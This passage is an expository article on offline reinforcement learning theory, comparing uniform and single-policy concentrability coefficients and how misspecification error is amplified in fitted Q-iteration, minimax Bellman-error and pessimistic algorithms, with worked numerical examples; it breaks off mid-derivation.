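# Uniform and single-policy concentrability in offline reinforcement learning bounds with misspecified function classes

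## What do coverage and approximation error mean in offline reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn to make sequences of decisions from the rewards those decisions bring. In the usual online form, the program tries out decisions and observes what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must choose a decision rule (a policy) using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and outcomes. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as cases where this restriction matters. In these settings, real patients or students are part of the environment, accurate simulators of them are hard to build, and experiments by a half-trained system could do harm.

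Two things limit what an offline learner can achieve. First, the dataset may contain little about the situations a good policy leads to. Second, there are far too many situations to list in a table, so the learner has to represent the long-run value of decisions with a restricted family of functions, such as linear functions of chosen features. The true value function may lie outside that family, a problem called misspecification.

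Suppose the function class is slightly wrong. How much worse than a good policy can the learned policy be, even with unlimited data? Does the answer depend on how well the data cover every policy the learner might have considered, or only on how well they cover one good policy?

Early guarantees depend on how well the data cover every policy, while guarantees for pessimistic algorithms, which choose the policy with the best lower estimate of its value, depend on coverage of only one. This improvement may not extend to errors caused by misspecification. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that offline learning under misspecification "remains poorly understood." Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound with explicit misspecification terms, so Steier's further claim that existing guarantees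 assume an exactly correct function class is too strong.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the discounted Markov decision process, which has finite but possibly very large sets of states and actions. In state s, the decision-maker takes action a, receives a reward R(s, a) between 0 and R_max, and moves to a next state s' drawn from a distribution P that depends only on s and a. The first state is drawn from a distribution d₀. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

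A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

No policy can have a value above V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how many steps ahead matter.

The function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. Then J(π) is the average of Q^π(s, π) over starting states. What makes Q^π learnable without following whole trajectories is a consistency condition between one step and the next. The evaluation operator T^π turns any function f into another function:

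(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ f(s', π) ]

Q^π is the only function this operator leaves unchanged. For any other f, the difference f − T^π f is its Bellman error, which measures how far f's value at each state-action pair is from the value implied by the expected reward and f's values at the next step.

For the optimal policy there is a similar condition with a maximum in place of an average. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, write the optimality operator T as

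(T f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a' of f(s', a') ]

and its only fixed point is Q*, the value function of an optimal policy. Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally from every state by taking the action with the highest Q* value.

Two distributions over state-action pairs carry the rest of the argument. The occupancy d^π describes where a policy goes:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a, following π)

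The factor (1 − γ) makes these numbers add up to one. In the standard idealisation, the dataset holds n independent records (s, a, r, s'), with each pair (s, a) drawn from the data distribution μ and the next state from the true dynamics. Real logs contain whole trajectories, whose steps depend on one another, and proofs for that case need extra work. The learner may have access to μ, but it generally cannot compute d^π, because occupancy depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

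### Statistical error and approximation error

The learner picks a class F of candidate value functions and fits them to the data. Part of the error comes from having only n records. For a finite class in which the fitting problem is otherwise well posed, this statistical error is of order V_max √(log(|F|/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, so quadrupling the data halves it. The approximation error ε is the error that remains as n goes to infinity because no function in F is correct.

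*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-step problem in which both appear. The task is to learn a reward function from logged contexts, such as prompts, with several actions and rewards recorded for each. The true reward is a function f* inside the class plus an arbitrary term b* that depends only on the context. The error bound for direct regression on the rewards has several terms that shrink as contexts and samples accumulate, plus a fixed term equal to twice the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves. If ε² denotes that smallest error, the bound on the unsquared error cannot fall below √2 ε.

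Lee and colleagues also show that regression on the difference between two rewards in the same context cancels b* and removes the ε term from the bound. Approximation error therefore depends on the target the learner fits as well as on the function class. Taking differences works here because the misfit is the same for every action in a context, which there is usually no reason to expect in a multi-step problem.

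The size of ε also depends on how one measures it. For a distribution ν over state-action pairs, let

RMS_ν(g) = √( E_ν[ g(s, a)² ] )

be the root-mean-square size of a function g. The L2(μ) error is this quantity under the data distribution. The sup-norm error is the largest absolute error at any pair. The two can differ wildly. An error of 10 on pairs that make up one millionth of the data, and zero elsewhere, has an L2(μ) size of 0.01 and a sup-norm size of 10.

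Least-squares regression controls only the root-mean-square error under the data distribution. The textbook inequality that bounds value error by Bellman error, ‖f − Q^π‖_∞ ≤ ‖f − T^π f‖_∞ / (1 − γ), requires control of the sup-norm error. The sup-norm error bounds the root-mean-square error under every distribution, but keeping it small is a far stricter requirement on a function class. Throughout, ε stands for an unsquared error. Chen and Jiang define theirs as a squared error, as do Xie and colleagues, so their ε corresponds to ε² here.

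The minimal requirement on the function class F is realizability, which means that F contains the target. The target is Q* for methods that look for the optimal value function directly, and Q^π for every policy π in some class Π for methods that evaluate policies and then choose among them. When realizability holds only approximately, authors measure the error in different ways. Chen and Jiang use the smallest Bellman error under μ that any function in F attains. Xie and colleagues take each function's largest Bellman error under the occupancy of any policy in Π, then use the smallest such value over F. This maximum over policies is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of ε, not the coefficient that multiplies ε.

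Realizability is enough for ordinary regression, but most analyses of reinforcement learning also assume Bellman completeness. This means that applying the Bellman operator T to any function in F gives a function in F or in a separate helper class G. Completeness matters because algorithms such as fitted Q-iteration repeatedly regress the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the current estimate f. The true regression function is T f, so each round is misspecified unless the class contains T f. Violation of completeness is usually measured as the largest L2(μ) distance, over all f in F, from T f to the nearest function in the class.

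Completeness is an odd modelling assumption because enlarging a class can break it. In a process where all rewards are zero, Q* = 0, so a class F containing only the zero function is realizable and complete. If we add the constant function 1, F is still realizable, but T maps 1 to the constant γ, which is not in F. With γ = 0.9, the completeness error rises from 0 to 0.1.

Without completeness, good coverage and realizability are not enough for learning from a reasonable amount of data. Chen and Jiang conjectured this, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved it. Learning therefore requires a stronger assumption about either the coverage or what the class can represent.

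### Coverage of every policy and coverage of one

The single-policy concentrability coefficient of a policy π compares its occupancy with the data:

C_π = the largest value of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all state-action pairs

A pair that neither π nor the data reach counts as zero, but C_π is infinite if π reaches a pair that the data do not. Since both distributions sum to one, C_π is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the data come from π's occupancy. Uniform concentrability, C_all, is the largest C_π over the policy class.

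In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) based their analysis on the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy alone. When this coefficient is 1, the dataset records expert behaviour, and imitation is a sensible strategy. If μ gives every state-action pair a probability of at least μ_min, the coefficient is at most 1/μ_min. They state their results for the optimal policy for simplicity and note that any other comparator policy could be used instead.

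Uniform coverage is much harder to achieve than coverage of a single policy. Chen and Jiang, who credit the original definition to Munos (2003), use a version that bounds the ratio separately at every time step and for every policy, including policies that change over time. Consider a tree-shaped process with two actions at each of 20 steps, where paths never rejoin. For every path, some policy follows it with certainty, so the data would have to give substantial probability to each of about a million endings at the last step. This is impossible because the probabilities sum to one, and the uniform coefficient is at least 2²⁰ for any data distribution μ. A dataset that follows one path, however, covers that path very well.

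Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, makes the same point with the game of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy. Uniform sampling would make the coefficient finite, but it would then grow with the number of positions. By contrast, Jiang and Xie explain that in a low-rank process, where the transition probabilities factor through d hidden dimensions, some data distribution always has a uniform coefficient of at most d times the number of actions. Assuming a small C_all is therefore partly an assumption about the environment, not just about how the data were collected.

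These coefficients enter error bounds through a short calculation. For any function g,

RMS_{d^π}(g)² = Σ μ(s, a) · [d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a)] · g(s, a)² ≤ C_π · RMS_μ(g)²

where the sum runs over all pairs. (Pairs with μ = 0 cause no trouble: if C_π is finite, π never visits them.) Taking square roots, the root-mean-square error under d^π is at most √C_π times that under μ. The inequality is an equality when g is non-zero only at the pair with the largest ratio, so nobody can improve it without knowing something more about where the errors fall.

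The occupancy d^π is the right place to send the error, because of an identity that Jiang and Xie call Bellman error telescoping. Let J_f(π) be the value that one would assign to π by trusting f, that is, the average of f(s, π) over starting states. Then

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] / (1 − γ)

The proof splits the visits counted by d^π into initial visits and successors of earlier visits. The average of f under d^π therefore equals (1 − γ) J_f(π) plus γ times the average of f(s', π). The average reward under d^π is (1 − γ) J(π). Substituting both into the average of f − R − γ f(s', π) leaves (1 − γ)(J_f(π) − J(π)).

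An average is never larger in size than a root mean square, so the change of measure gives

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C_π · RMS_μ(f − T^π f) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and the L2(μ) Bellman error is 0.01, then with C_π = 1 the value estimate is off by at most 1, out of a possible 100. With C_π = 100, it may be off by 10. If the Bellman error is statistical, more data will shrink it, and a large coefficient only raises the amount of data needed. If the error comes from misspecification, the factor √C_π still multiplies it however much data is collected, an effect called misspecification amplification.

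The density ratio can overstate the problem, since it allows for errors of any shape, including shapes that no function in F could produce. Xie and colleagues therefore use a finer quantity, the Bellman transfer coefficient. For a target distribution ν it is the largest value, over functions f in F, of

RMS_ν(f − T^π f)² / RMS_μ(f − T^π f)²

The transfer coefficient never exceeds the largest density ratio ν/μ, by the change of measure, and it can be far smaller. If F is linear in some features and Bellman complete, the data only have to cover the feature directions that π visits, and the transfer coefficient can be finite even when C_π is infinite. Jiang and Xie describe an even tighter version that averages the Bellman error before squaring it, so that positive and negative errors cancel. For such a linear class, the data then only have to cover one direction, the average feature vector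 of π.

The linear result relies on completeness, however, because the Bellman error f − T^π f must also be linear in the features. In a misspecified class it may not be, and the part of T^π f outside the class can be large at state-action pairs missing from the data, even if the data cover every feature direction. The definition of the transfer coefficient remains valid, but the easy way of bounding it no longer works.

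### Two actions, one step

The smallest example of the difference between the coefficients has one state, one step and two actions. Action a1 appears in 99% of the data records and a2 in 1%. In a one-step problem, the occupancy is the probability that a policy takes each action. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define the all-policy and single-policy coefficients for one-step problems in the same way, as ratios of action probabilities.

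| Policy | Ratio at a1 | Ratio at a2 | C_π | √C_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| a2 in 5% of cases | 0.96 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Each action half the time | 0.51 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| Always a2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

For a policy that always takes one action, the coefficient is the inverse of that action's share of the data. Uniform concentrability, C_all, is therefore 100, even though the data cover a1 almost perfectly. It would fall to 1.01 if the policy class contained only the policy in the first row, so C_all depends on the policy class as well as the data.

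Collecting more records of the same kind does not change any number in the table. A thousand records include about ten of a2 and a million include about ten thousand, so the ratio is 100 in both cases. Statistical error still shrinks to zero as records are added. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic rule for such one-step problems falls short of the optimal action by an amount of order √(C/n), where C is the optimal action's coefficient and n is the number of records. If a2 is optimal, the shortfall is about 0.1 with ten thousand records and 0.01 with a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

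Approximation error does not follow this pattern. Suppose the best function in the class is exactly right about a1 and wrong by 0.1 about a2. Its L2(μ) error is only 0.01. For a policy that always takes a2, the error is 0.1 at every sample size, which is larger by the full factor of √100. For the policy that always takes a1, the error is zero, and it could not exceed about 0.01005 for any function with the same L2(μ) error.

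Guarantees for pessimistic algorithms usually take a comparator form. They bound J(π) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the learned policy and π is any policy chosen for comparison, by an amount b(C_π) that grows with the comparator's coefficient. Since the comparator is free, such a guarantee amounts to

J(π̂) ≥ the largest value, over comparators π, of J(π) − b(C_π)

Jiang and Xie point out that the bound can be informative even if the data do not cover the optimal policy, because a decent policy that the data do cover can serve as the comparator. But in the two-action problem, a learner that returns a1 meets any guarantee against a1, even if a2 is much better. If a2 never appears in the data, its coefficient is infinite, and no bound of this kind limits the loss relative to a2. A cleverer algorithm could not fix this without further assumptions, because the same data are consistent with a2 being excellent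 or terrible.

A claim that an algorithm is near-optimal under single-policy concentrability therefore includes the assumption that whoever collected the data at least sometimes took the actions an optimal policy would take in the states that policy would visit.

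## Why do fitted Q-iteration bounds charge for the worst-covered policy?

Fitted Q-iteration learns a value function through a series of regressions, each with labels computed from the previous estimate. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) describes it as the theoretical prototype of the popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm DQN. Errors in earlier regressions carry into later ones, so the error bound depends on the states and actions that many different policies would visit, including policies the learner discards.

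### One round of regression

The algorithm starts from any function f₀ in the class F and repeats two steps for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1:

1. For each record (s, a, r, s'), compute the label y = r + γ max over a' of f_k(s', a').
2. Let f_{k+1} be the function in F with the smallest average squared difference between f(s, a) and y.

After K rounds, fitted Q-iteration returns the greedy policy of f_K, which takes the action with the highest f_K value in each state. We write π_k for the greedy policy of f_k.

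The true regression function is T f_k, so with unlimited data f_{k+1} is the function in F closest to T f_k in L2(μ). The round's error is then e_k = T f_k − f_{k+1}, and its L2(μ) norm is at most ε, the completeness error of F. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, call ε the inherent Bellman error. They studied a version in which a simulator supplies the samples, and showed that a finite sample adds a term to ε that more samples can make arbitrarily small.

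This ε can be large even when F contains Q*. Munos and Szepesvári cite counterexamples by Baird and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the iterates diverge even though the class contains the optimal value function and every update uses exact expectations. A milder failure occurs in the earlier example with zero rewards, γ = 0.9 and a class containing only the constants 0 and 1. If f₀ = 1, every label is 0.9 and the nearest function is 1, so every iterate is 1. Each round's error is 0.1, but the distance from Q* = 0 is 1, which equals 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …).

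### How an error reaches the final policy

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, traced the errors of all rounds through to the loss of the final policy, point by point, before taking any norm. He worked with value functions of states and noted that similar bounds hold for Q-functions. In the Q-function version, let P_k be the operator that averages a function over the next pair when π_k chooses the next action:

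(P_k g)(s, a) = E[ g(s', π_k) ]

Let P_opt do the same for the optimal policy. Then two inequalities hold at every pair:

Q* − f_{k+1} ≤ γ P_opt (Q* − f_k) + e_k

Q* − f_{k+1} ≥ γ P_k (Q* − f_k) + e_k

The upper bound holds because T f_k uses the next action that maximizes f_k, so it is at least as large as the same expression with the optimal policy's action. The lower bound holds because π_k's action maximizes f_k but may not maximize Q*.

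The operator T is not linear because it contains a maximum, but P_opt and P_k are linear. Applying the inequalities round after round therefore gives upper and lower bounds on Q* − f_K as sums of the individual errors. In the upper bound, the error e_k appears as γ^{K−k−1} (P_opt)^{K−k−1} e_k. In the lower bound, it appears as γ^{K−k−1} P_{K−1} … P_{k+1} e_k.

The loss of the final policy satisfies a similar inequality:

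Q* − Q^{π_K} ≤ γ (P_opt − P_K)(Q* − f_K) + γ P_K (Q* − Q^{π_K})

The loss appears on both sides, and substituting the inequality into itself again and again produces powers of γ P_K. Inserting the bounds on Q* − f_K and taking absolute values then gives

Q* − Q^{π_K} ≤ Σ_j γ^j P_K^j Σ_{k<K} γ^{K−k} [ P_opt^{K−k} + P_K P_{K−1} … P_{k+1} ] |e_k|

plus a term from the starting function f₀ that shrinks like γ^K.

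The operator products weight |e_k| according to where a sequence of policies leads from a given starting point. The sequence follows the final policy π_K for a random number of steps, then either the optimal policy for K − k steps or π_K, π_{K−1}, …, π_{k+1} for one step each. The greedy policies appear in reverse order because the regression fits f_K to the best value of f_{K−1} at the next state, f_{K−1} to the best value of f_{K−2}, and so on. An error made in the first round therefore reaches f_K through the actions that π_{K−1}, π_{K−2} and their predecessors would choose in turn.

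The dataset has to cover this sequence of policies, even though nobody runs it, because the regression controls e_k only on average under μ. Every π_k depends on the fitted functions, so nobody can list the sequence before seeing the data. The proof therefore takes a maximum over all sequences of policies that could occur, which makes the bound depend on the worst-covered one.

### The early concentrability coefficients

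To pass from this inequality to a bound in terms of ε, Munos used the change of measure from μ to the distribution at the end of each journey. He defined

c(m) = the largest value of (ν P^{π₁} P^{π₂} … P^{π_m})(s) / μ(s)

over all states s and all sequences of m policies. Here ν is the distribution of starting states, μ is the data distribution over states, and the numerator is the probability of being in s after m steps. The coefficient in his bound is a weighted average of these ratios:

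C₂ = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m)

The weight m counts the ways of dividing m steps between the initial stretch under the final policy and the rest of the journey. If every round has an L2(μ) error of at most ε, then in the limit of many rounds the root-mean-square loss over starting states is at most

2γ √C₂ ε / (1 − γ)²

The discount factors come from summing the weights in the pointwise inequality. The sum over j contributes 1/(1 − γ), the sum over rounds contributes γ/(1 − γ), and the two routes in the brackets contribute the 2. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) gives a bound of the same order on the average loss of a fitted Q-function's greedy policy, with 4 in place of 2γ.

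At γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, so an error of 0.01 per round gives a bound of 198 even when C₂ = 1. That is more than 100, the most any policy can lose when rewards are between 0 and 1. Xie and Jiang cite a result by Scherrer and Lesner (2012) that the quadratic dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is tight for approximate value iteration, so a more careful proof cannot remove it in general.

A simpler coefficient, usually written C(μ), dates from a 2003 paper by Munos on approximate policy iteration, a related method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. C(μ) is the largest ratio p(s' | s, a)/μ(s') over all transitions. It is never smaller than C₂, but it let Munos bound the loss at the worst starting state, with the same factor 2γ/(1 − γ)². If μ is uniform over N states, a single deterministic transition makes C(μ) equal to N, while C₂ can be as small as 1. This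 happens when every policy permutes the states, because a uniform distribution then stays uniform. When some policy sends every state to the same state, both coefficients equal N.

Munos also analyzed a chain of N states in which the two actions move left or right, succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise do nothing. The two end states are absorbing and give a reward of 1, and the function class contains linear functions of the state's position. He showed that c(m) ≤ 1 + 0.9m when μ and ν are uniform, so C₂ is bounded however long the chain is. The L2(μ) error per round is √(2N − 4)/N, so the bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√N. A bound based on the sup-norm error does not shrink, because that error is 1/2 here.

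The coefficient does not depend on N, but it can still be large. At γ = 0.99, the inequality for c(m) gives C₂ ≤ 180, and the bound on the loss falls below the trivial value of 100 only once the chain has about 14 million states. The true loss in this example is zero, because the fitted functions are constant and the optimal policy is one of their greedy policies.

Munos and Szepesvári extended the analysis to continuous state spaces and finite samples, using the same coefficient C₂. In the limit of infinite data, their error bound converges to a positive number controlled by the inherent Bellman error. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) extended this work to data from a single long trajectory. Xie and Jiang list the coefficient from that paper among those that take the largest ratio at each time step.

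Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest density ratio with an expected squared ratio. The gain comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If w = d/μ is the ratio for some target distribution d, then

E_d |g| = E_μ[ w |g| ] ≤ √( E_μ[w²] ) · RMS_μ(g)

and E_μ[w²] is never larger than the maximum of w. In the earlier problem with two actions, where a2 makes up 1% of the data, a policy that takes a2 in 5% of cases has a largest ratio of 5 but a mean squared ratio of only 1.16. The refinement does nothing for the policy that always takes a2, because both quantities are 100. It therefore helps with policies that occasionally enter thinly covered regions, and much less with a maximum over a class that contains a policy living there.

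Farahmand and colleagues also found that errors in later rounds contribute more to the loss, because the factor γ^{K−k} above shrinks the contribution of earlier ones. At γ = 0.99, an error made 500 rounds before the end has a weight below 0.01. A learner that can draw fresh samples can therefore limit the effect of statistical error by saving most of them for the final rounds. But misspecification can recur in every round, including the last.

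None of these coefficients is easy to use in practice. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* that they depend on every state that any policy can reach, so it is hard to infer from them which data distribution to collect.

### Minimising the Bellman error directly

Much of the complexity above arises because fitted Q-iteration makes f_{k+1} close to T f_k, which does not guarantee that the final function f_K is close to T f_K. An algorithm that directly minimises the Bellman error f − T f of a single function has a shorter analysis.

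For any function f with greedy policy π_f, and any comparator policy π, Xie and Jiang prove that

J(π) − J(π_f) ≤ { E_{d^π}[ T f − f ] + E_{d^{π_f}}[ f − T f ] } / (1 − γ)

Since π_f is greedy, trusting f gives it at least as high a value as π. In symbols, J_f(π_f) ≥ J_f(π), and so

J(π) − J(π_f) ≤ [ J(π) − J_f(π) ] + [ J_f(π_f) − J(π_f) ]

Telescoping the Bellman errors turns each bracket into an average Bellman error under the occupancy of its policy. The comparator's bracket contains T^π f, which is at most T f. The learned policy's bracket contains T^{π_f} f, which equals T f because π_f is greedy with respect to f.

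The comparator term is large if f is too low where the comparator visits, and the learned-policy term is large if f is too high where its own greedy policy visits. Only these two policies' occupancies appear, with a single factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Estimating the Bellman error from data takes some care. Let ℓ(g; f) be the average over the dataset of the squared difference between g(s, a) and r + γ max over a' of f(s', a'). The obvious estimate ℓ(f; f) is too large, because it includes the random variation of the next state as well as the Bellman error. Drawing two independent next states from the same pair would solve the problem, but a fixed dataset rarely contains them. The minimax algorithm that Chen and Jiang analysed, which Xie and Jiang call MSBO, instead uses a helper class G to estimate the variation and subtract it:

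f̂ = the function f in F that minimises the maximum over g in G of ℓ(f; f) − ℓ(g; f)

With unlimited data, the quantity being minimised is

RMS_μ(f − T f)² − min over g in G of RMS_μ(g − T f)²

If G contains T f, the subtracted part is zero and the estimate is exact. Otherwise it makes f look better than it is.

The class containing only 0 and 1 illustrates this. With G = F, the function 1 has a Bellman error of 0.1, but its nearest helper function is also 0.1 away from T f, so its score is zero and it ties with the correct function 0. Adding the constant 0.9 to the helper class raises the score of 1 to 0.01 and leaves the score of 0 unchanged, so the algorithm picks 0. Chen and Jiang had shown that when fitted Q-iteration converges, its solution matches that of the minimax algorithm with G = F. In this example, the function at which fitted Q-iteration gets stuck is one of the two tied minimisers.

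Let ε_F be the smallest L2(μ) Bellman error in F, and let ε_G be the largest L2(μ) distance from T f to G over all f in F. The score of f̂ is at most ε_F², and it understates the squared Bellman error of f̂ by at most ε_G². Therefore

RMS_μ(f̂ − T f̂) ≤ √(ε_F² + ε_G²) ≤ ε_F + ε_G

The same change of measure as before then bounds both terms of the performance inequality. After conversion from squared to unsquared errors, the misspecification part of the theorem by Xie and Jiang is

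2 √(2C) (ε_F + ε_G) / (1 − γ)

where C is the largest mean squared density ratio over the greedy policies of F. Since C is at most C_all, the misspecification term is of order ε √C_all/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, with C = 1 and a total error of 0.01, it comes to about 2.8, compared with 198 from the formula for fitted value iteration. The two bounds measure ε differently, but the missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for most of the gap.

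The theorem also contains a statistical term that shrinks like 1/√n and two terms that shrink like n^(−1/4). The slower terms are geometric means of a statistical error and an approximation error, so they vanish when the function classes have no approximation error. In that case the algorithm needs a number of records proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², while Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires a number proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

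### The cost of trusting the learned policy

We can choose a comparator policy that the data cover, but nothing in the algorithm steers the learned policy towards the data. Since we don't know in advance which policy the algorithm will return, the proof has to allow for every greedy policy that the function class could produce.

The two-action problem shows that this is more than caution in the proof. Suppose a1 pays 0.5 and a2 pays nothing, a1 makes up 99% of the data, and the misspecified class contains two functions:

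| Function | Value of a1 | Value of a2 | L2(μ) error | Greedy action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | a2 | 0.5 |
| g | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0995 | a1 | 0 |

In a one-step problem, fitted Q-iteration reduces to least-squares regression on the rewards, and with unlimited data it selects f because f has the smaller error. The greedy policy of f then takes a2 and loses 0.5. The data cover the comparator a1 almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.01, and f is exactly right about a1, so the comparator term is zero. The whole loss comes from the learned-policy term, which is √100 × 0.06 = 0.6. A bound with only the comparator's coefficient would limit the loss to roughly 0.12, so it would be false for this algorithm. Pessimistic algorithms remove the learned-policy term by changing how they choose f.

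Munos found a version of the two-occupancy structure in 2007. He observed that if μ is an equal mixture of the occupancies of the optimal policy and the learned policy, the coefficient disappears from the bound on the Bellman error. He considered the learned policy's half easy to obtain, since one can run the policy and collect data, and the optimal policy's half hard, since that policy is unknown. Offline learning reverses the difficulty, because a dataset of competent past decisions may resemble the optimal policy's occupancy, but nobody can run the learned policy to collect the other half.

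### Which policies the data must cover

The theorems differ in how many policies they involve and in whether they look at each time step separately.

| Bound | What the data must cover | Ratio | Horizon factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos, worst starting state | The next state after any state and action | Largest | 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Munos; Munos and Szepesvári | The state at every step, under every sequence of policies | Largest | 1/(1 − γ)² |
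| Chen and Jiang, fitted Q-iteration | The pair at every step, under every policy, including changing ones | Largest | 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Xie and Jiang, minimax algorithm | The occupancy of each greedy policy of F, and of the comparator | Mean square | 1/(1 − γ) |

Covering every greedy policy of a class is much easier than covering every sequence made from those policies. In the earlier tree-shaped process, suppose the functions in F have only two greedy policies between them, "always left" and "always right". A dataset drawn equally from their two occupancies has a coefficient of 2 for each policy, which is enough for the minimax algorithm if the comparator is one of them. An analysis of fitted Q-iteration must also account for paths that go left under one round's policy and right under the next. These paths reach branches absent from the data, so the coefficient for this analysis is infinite.

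Looking at each time step separately also adds slack. Xie and Jiang consider a long deterministic chain with only one action, where the data come from the occupancy of the only policy, so the occupancy ratio is 1. But at step t the process is always in one particular state, while μ gives that state a probability of only (1 − γ)γ^t. The ratio at each step is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, and so is any weighted average of these ratios.

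### Average rewards and continuous actions

Recent work on fitted Q-iteration has adapted the coverage condition to settings in which the classical one fails or loses its meaning. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, study policies that maximise the long-run average reward, without discounting. Their algorithm pulls each new function back towards the starting function, since plain value iteration may fail to converge here. Without a discount factor, the coefficient C has to bound the density ratio after every sequence of policies of every length. Their bound on the loss after K rounds is

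√C [ 8D/(K + 2) + (2K/3) ε ]

where D is the L2(μ) distance from the starting function to the optimal one and ε is the largest L2(μ) error in any round.

The second part grows with the number of rounds, K. Lee and Ryu use enough data to reduce each round's error to order 1/K², but more data cannot do this for misspecification error. The best K then balances the two parts and gives a loss bound of order √(C D ε). With D = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.45 √C after 33 rounds, and making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the bound only by a factor of ten.

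When actions are continuous and the data come from smoothly spread exploration noise, every density ratio for a greedy policy is infinite, because the policy picks one exact action in each state and the data have zero probability of containing it. Haußmann and colleagues instead compare the data with a blurred version of the greedy policy, which averages the action over a small window of radius σ. For d-dimensional actions, the blurred ratio is of order σ^(−d). The bound must then also include how much the Bellman errors can vary within the window, which is of order σ if they are Lipschitz (they change at a limited rate).

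Balancing these two effects gives a loss of order N^(−1/(d + 2)) after N transitions, for Lipschitz errors and bounded transition densities. With six-dimensional actions, halving the loss takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for finitely many actions. Haußmann and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve this exponent under their conditions. Their data arrive in fresh batches during learning, with some exploration everywhere, so the coverage condition does not involve the unknown greedy policies. For a fixed approximation error ε, minimising σ^(−d/2) ε + σ over the window size σ suggests a loss of order ε^(2/(d + 2)), or the fourth root of ε in six dimensions.

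In *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026) let each action be an entire function, such as a radiation intensity map. Instead of using density ratios, they consider how well the data can reveal the policy-relevant differences between fitted value functions and their targets. Under their condition, an error of size e on the data becomes an error of order e^θ at the actions the policy selects, for some θ between 0 and 1. In one of their examples θ is 8/9, although every action the policies can select lies at a positive distance from all the logged actions.

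This condition resembles the Bellman transfer coefficient more than a density ratio, but it is still uniform because it takes the worst policy in a smooth class separately at every state. It also helps little with misspecification, because Lin and colleagues have to control the distance between the true target and its approximation over all states and actions, including those far from the data.

### Does any algorithm need this much coverage?

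Chen and Jiang asked whether some assumption of this kind is necessary. According to Santos and colleagues, Chen and Jiang's lower bound shows that learning from a polynomial number of samples is impossible if the process's dynamics are unrestricted.

The tree-shaped process shows how such a result can arise. Suppose exactly one of the million or so endings pays a reward, and F contains the optimal value function for every possible position of that ending. The class is realizable, and the logarithm of its size, which enters statistical bounds, is only about 14. But a dataset of a thousand records can include at most a thousand of the endings, whatever distribution the data come from. For almost every position of the reward, the dataset doesn't include the rewarded ending, and no algorithm can do better than guess.

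This argument shows that a good function class cannot replace coverage, but not that the data must cover every policy. In the tree, the learner fails because the data miss the optimal policy's path, which makes the single-policy coefficient enormous too. If the data followed that path often, they would include the reward, and an algorithm could repeat the path. The need to cover all the other policies comes from algorithms that act on untested high estimates, as least squares does in the two-action example.

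## How does pessimism make the guarantee depend on one comparator policy?

Pessimistic algorithms give each policy a value estimate that is unlikely to exceed its true value, then return the policy with the highest estimate. They thus avoid choosing a policy because of a high estimate that the data haven't tested. The proof that this helps is a few lines long when the function class is correct.

### The argument for a correct function class

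Let L(π) be an estimate of J(π) computed from the data. Suppose that, with high probability, L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy π in the class Π. The algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the largest L. For any comparator π in Π,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π)

The left inequality holds because the lower estimate of π̂ is valid, and the right one because π̂ maximises L. Subtracting from J(π) gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π)

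The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the comparator, and the learned policy does not appear in it.

To see where the learned policy drops out, compare this with an algorithm that maximises an ordinary estimate Ĵ. Its loss satisfies

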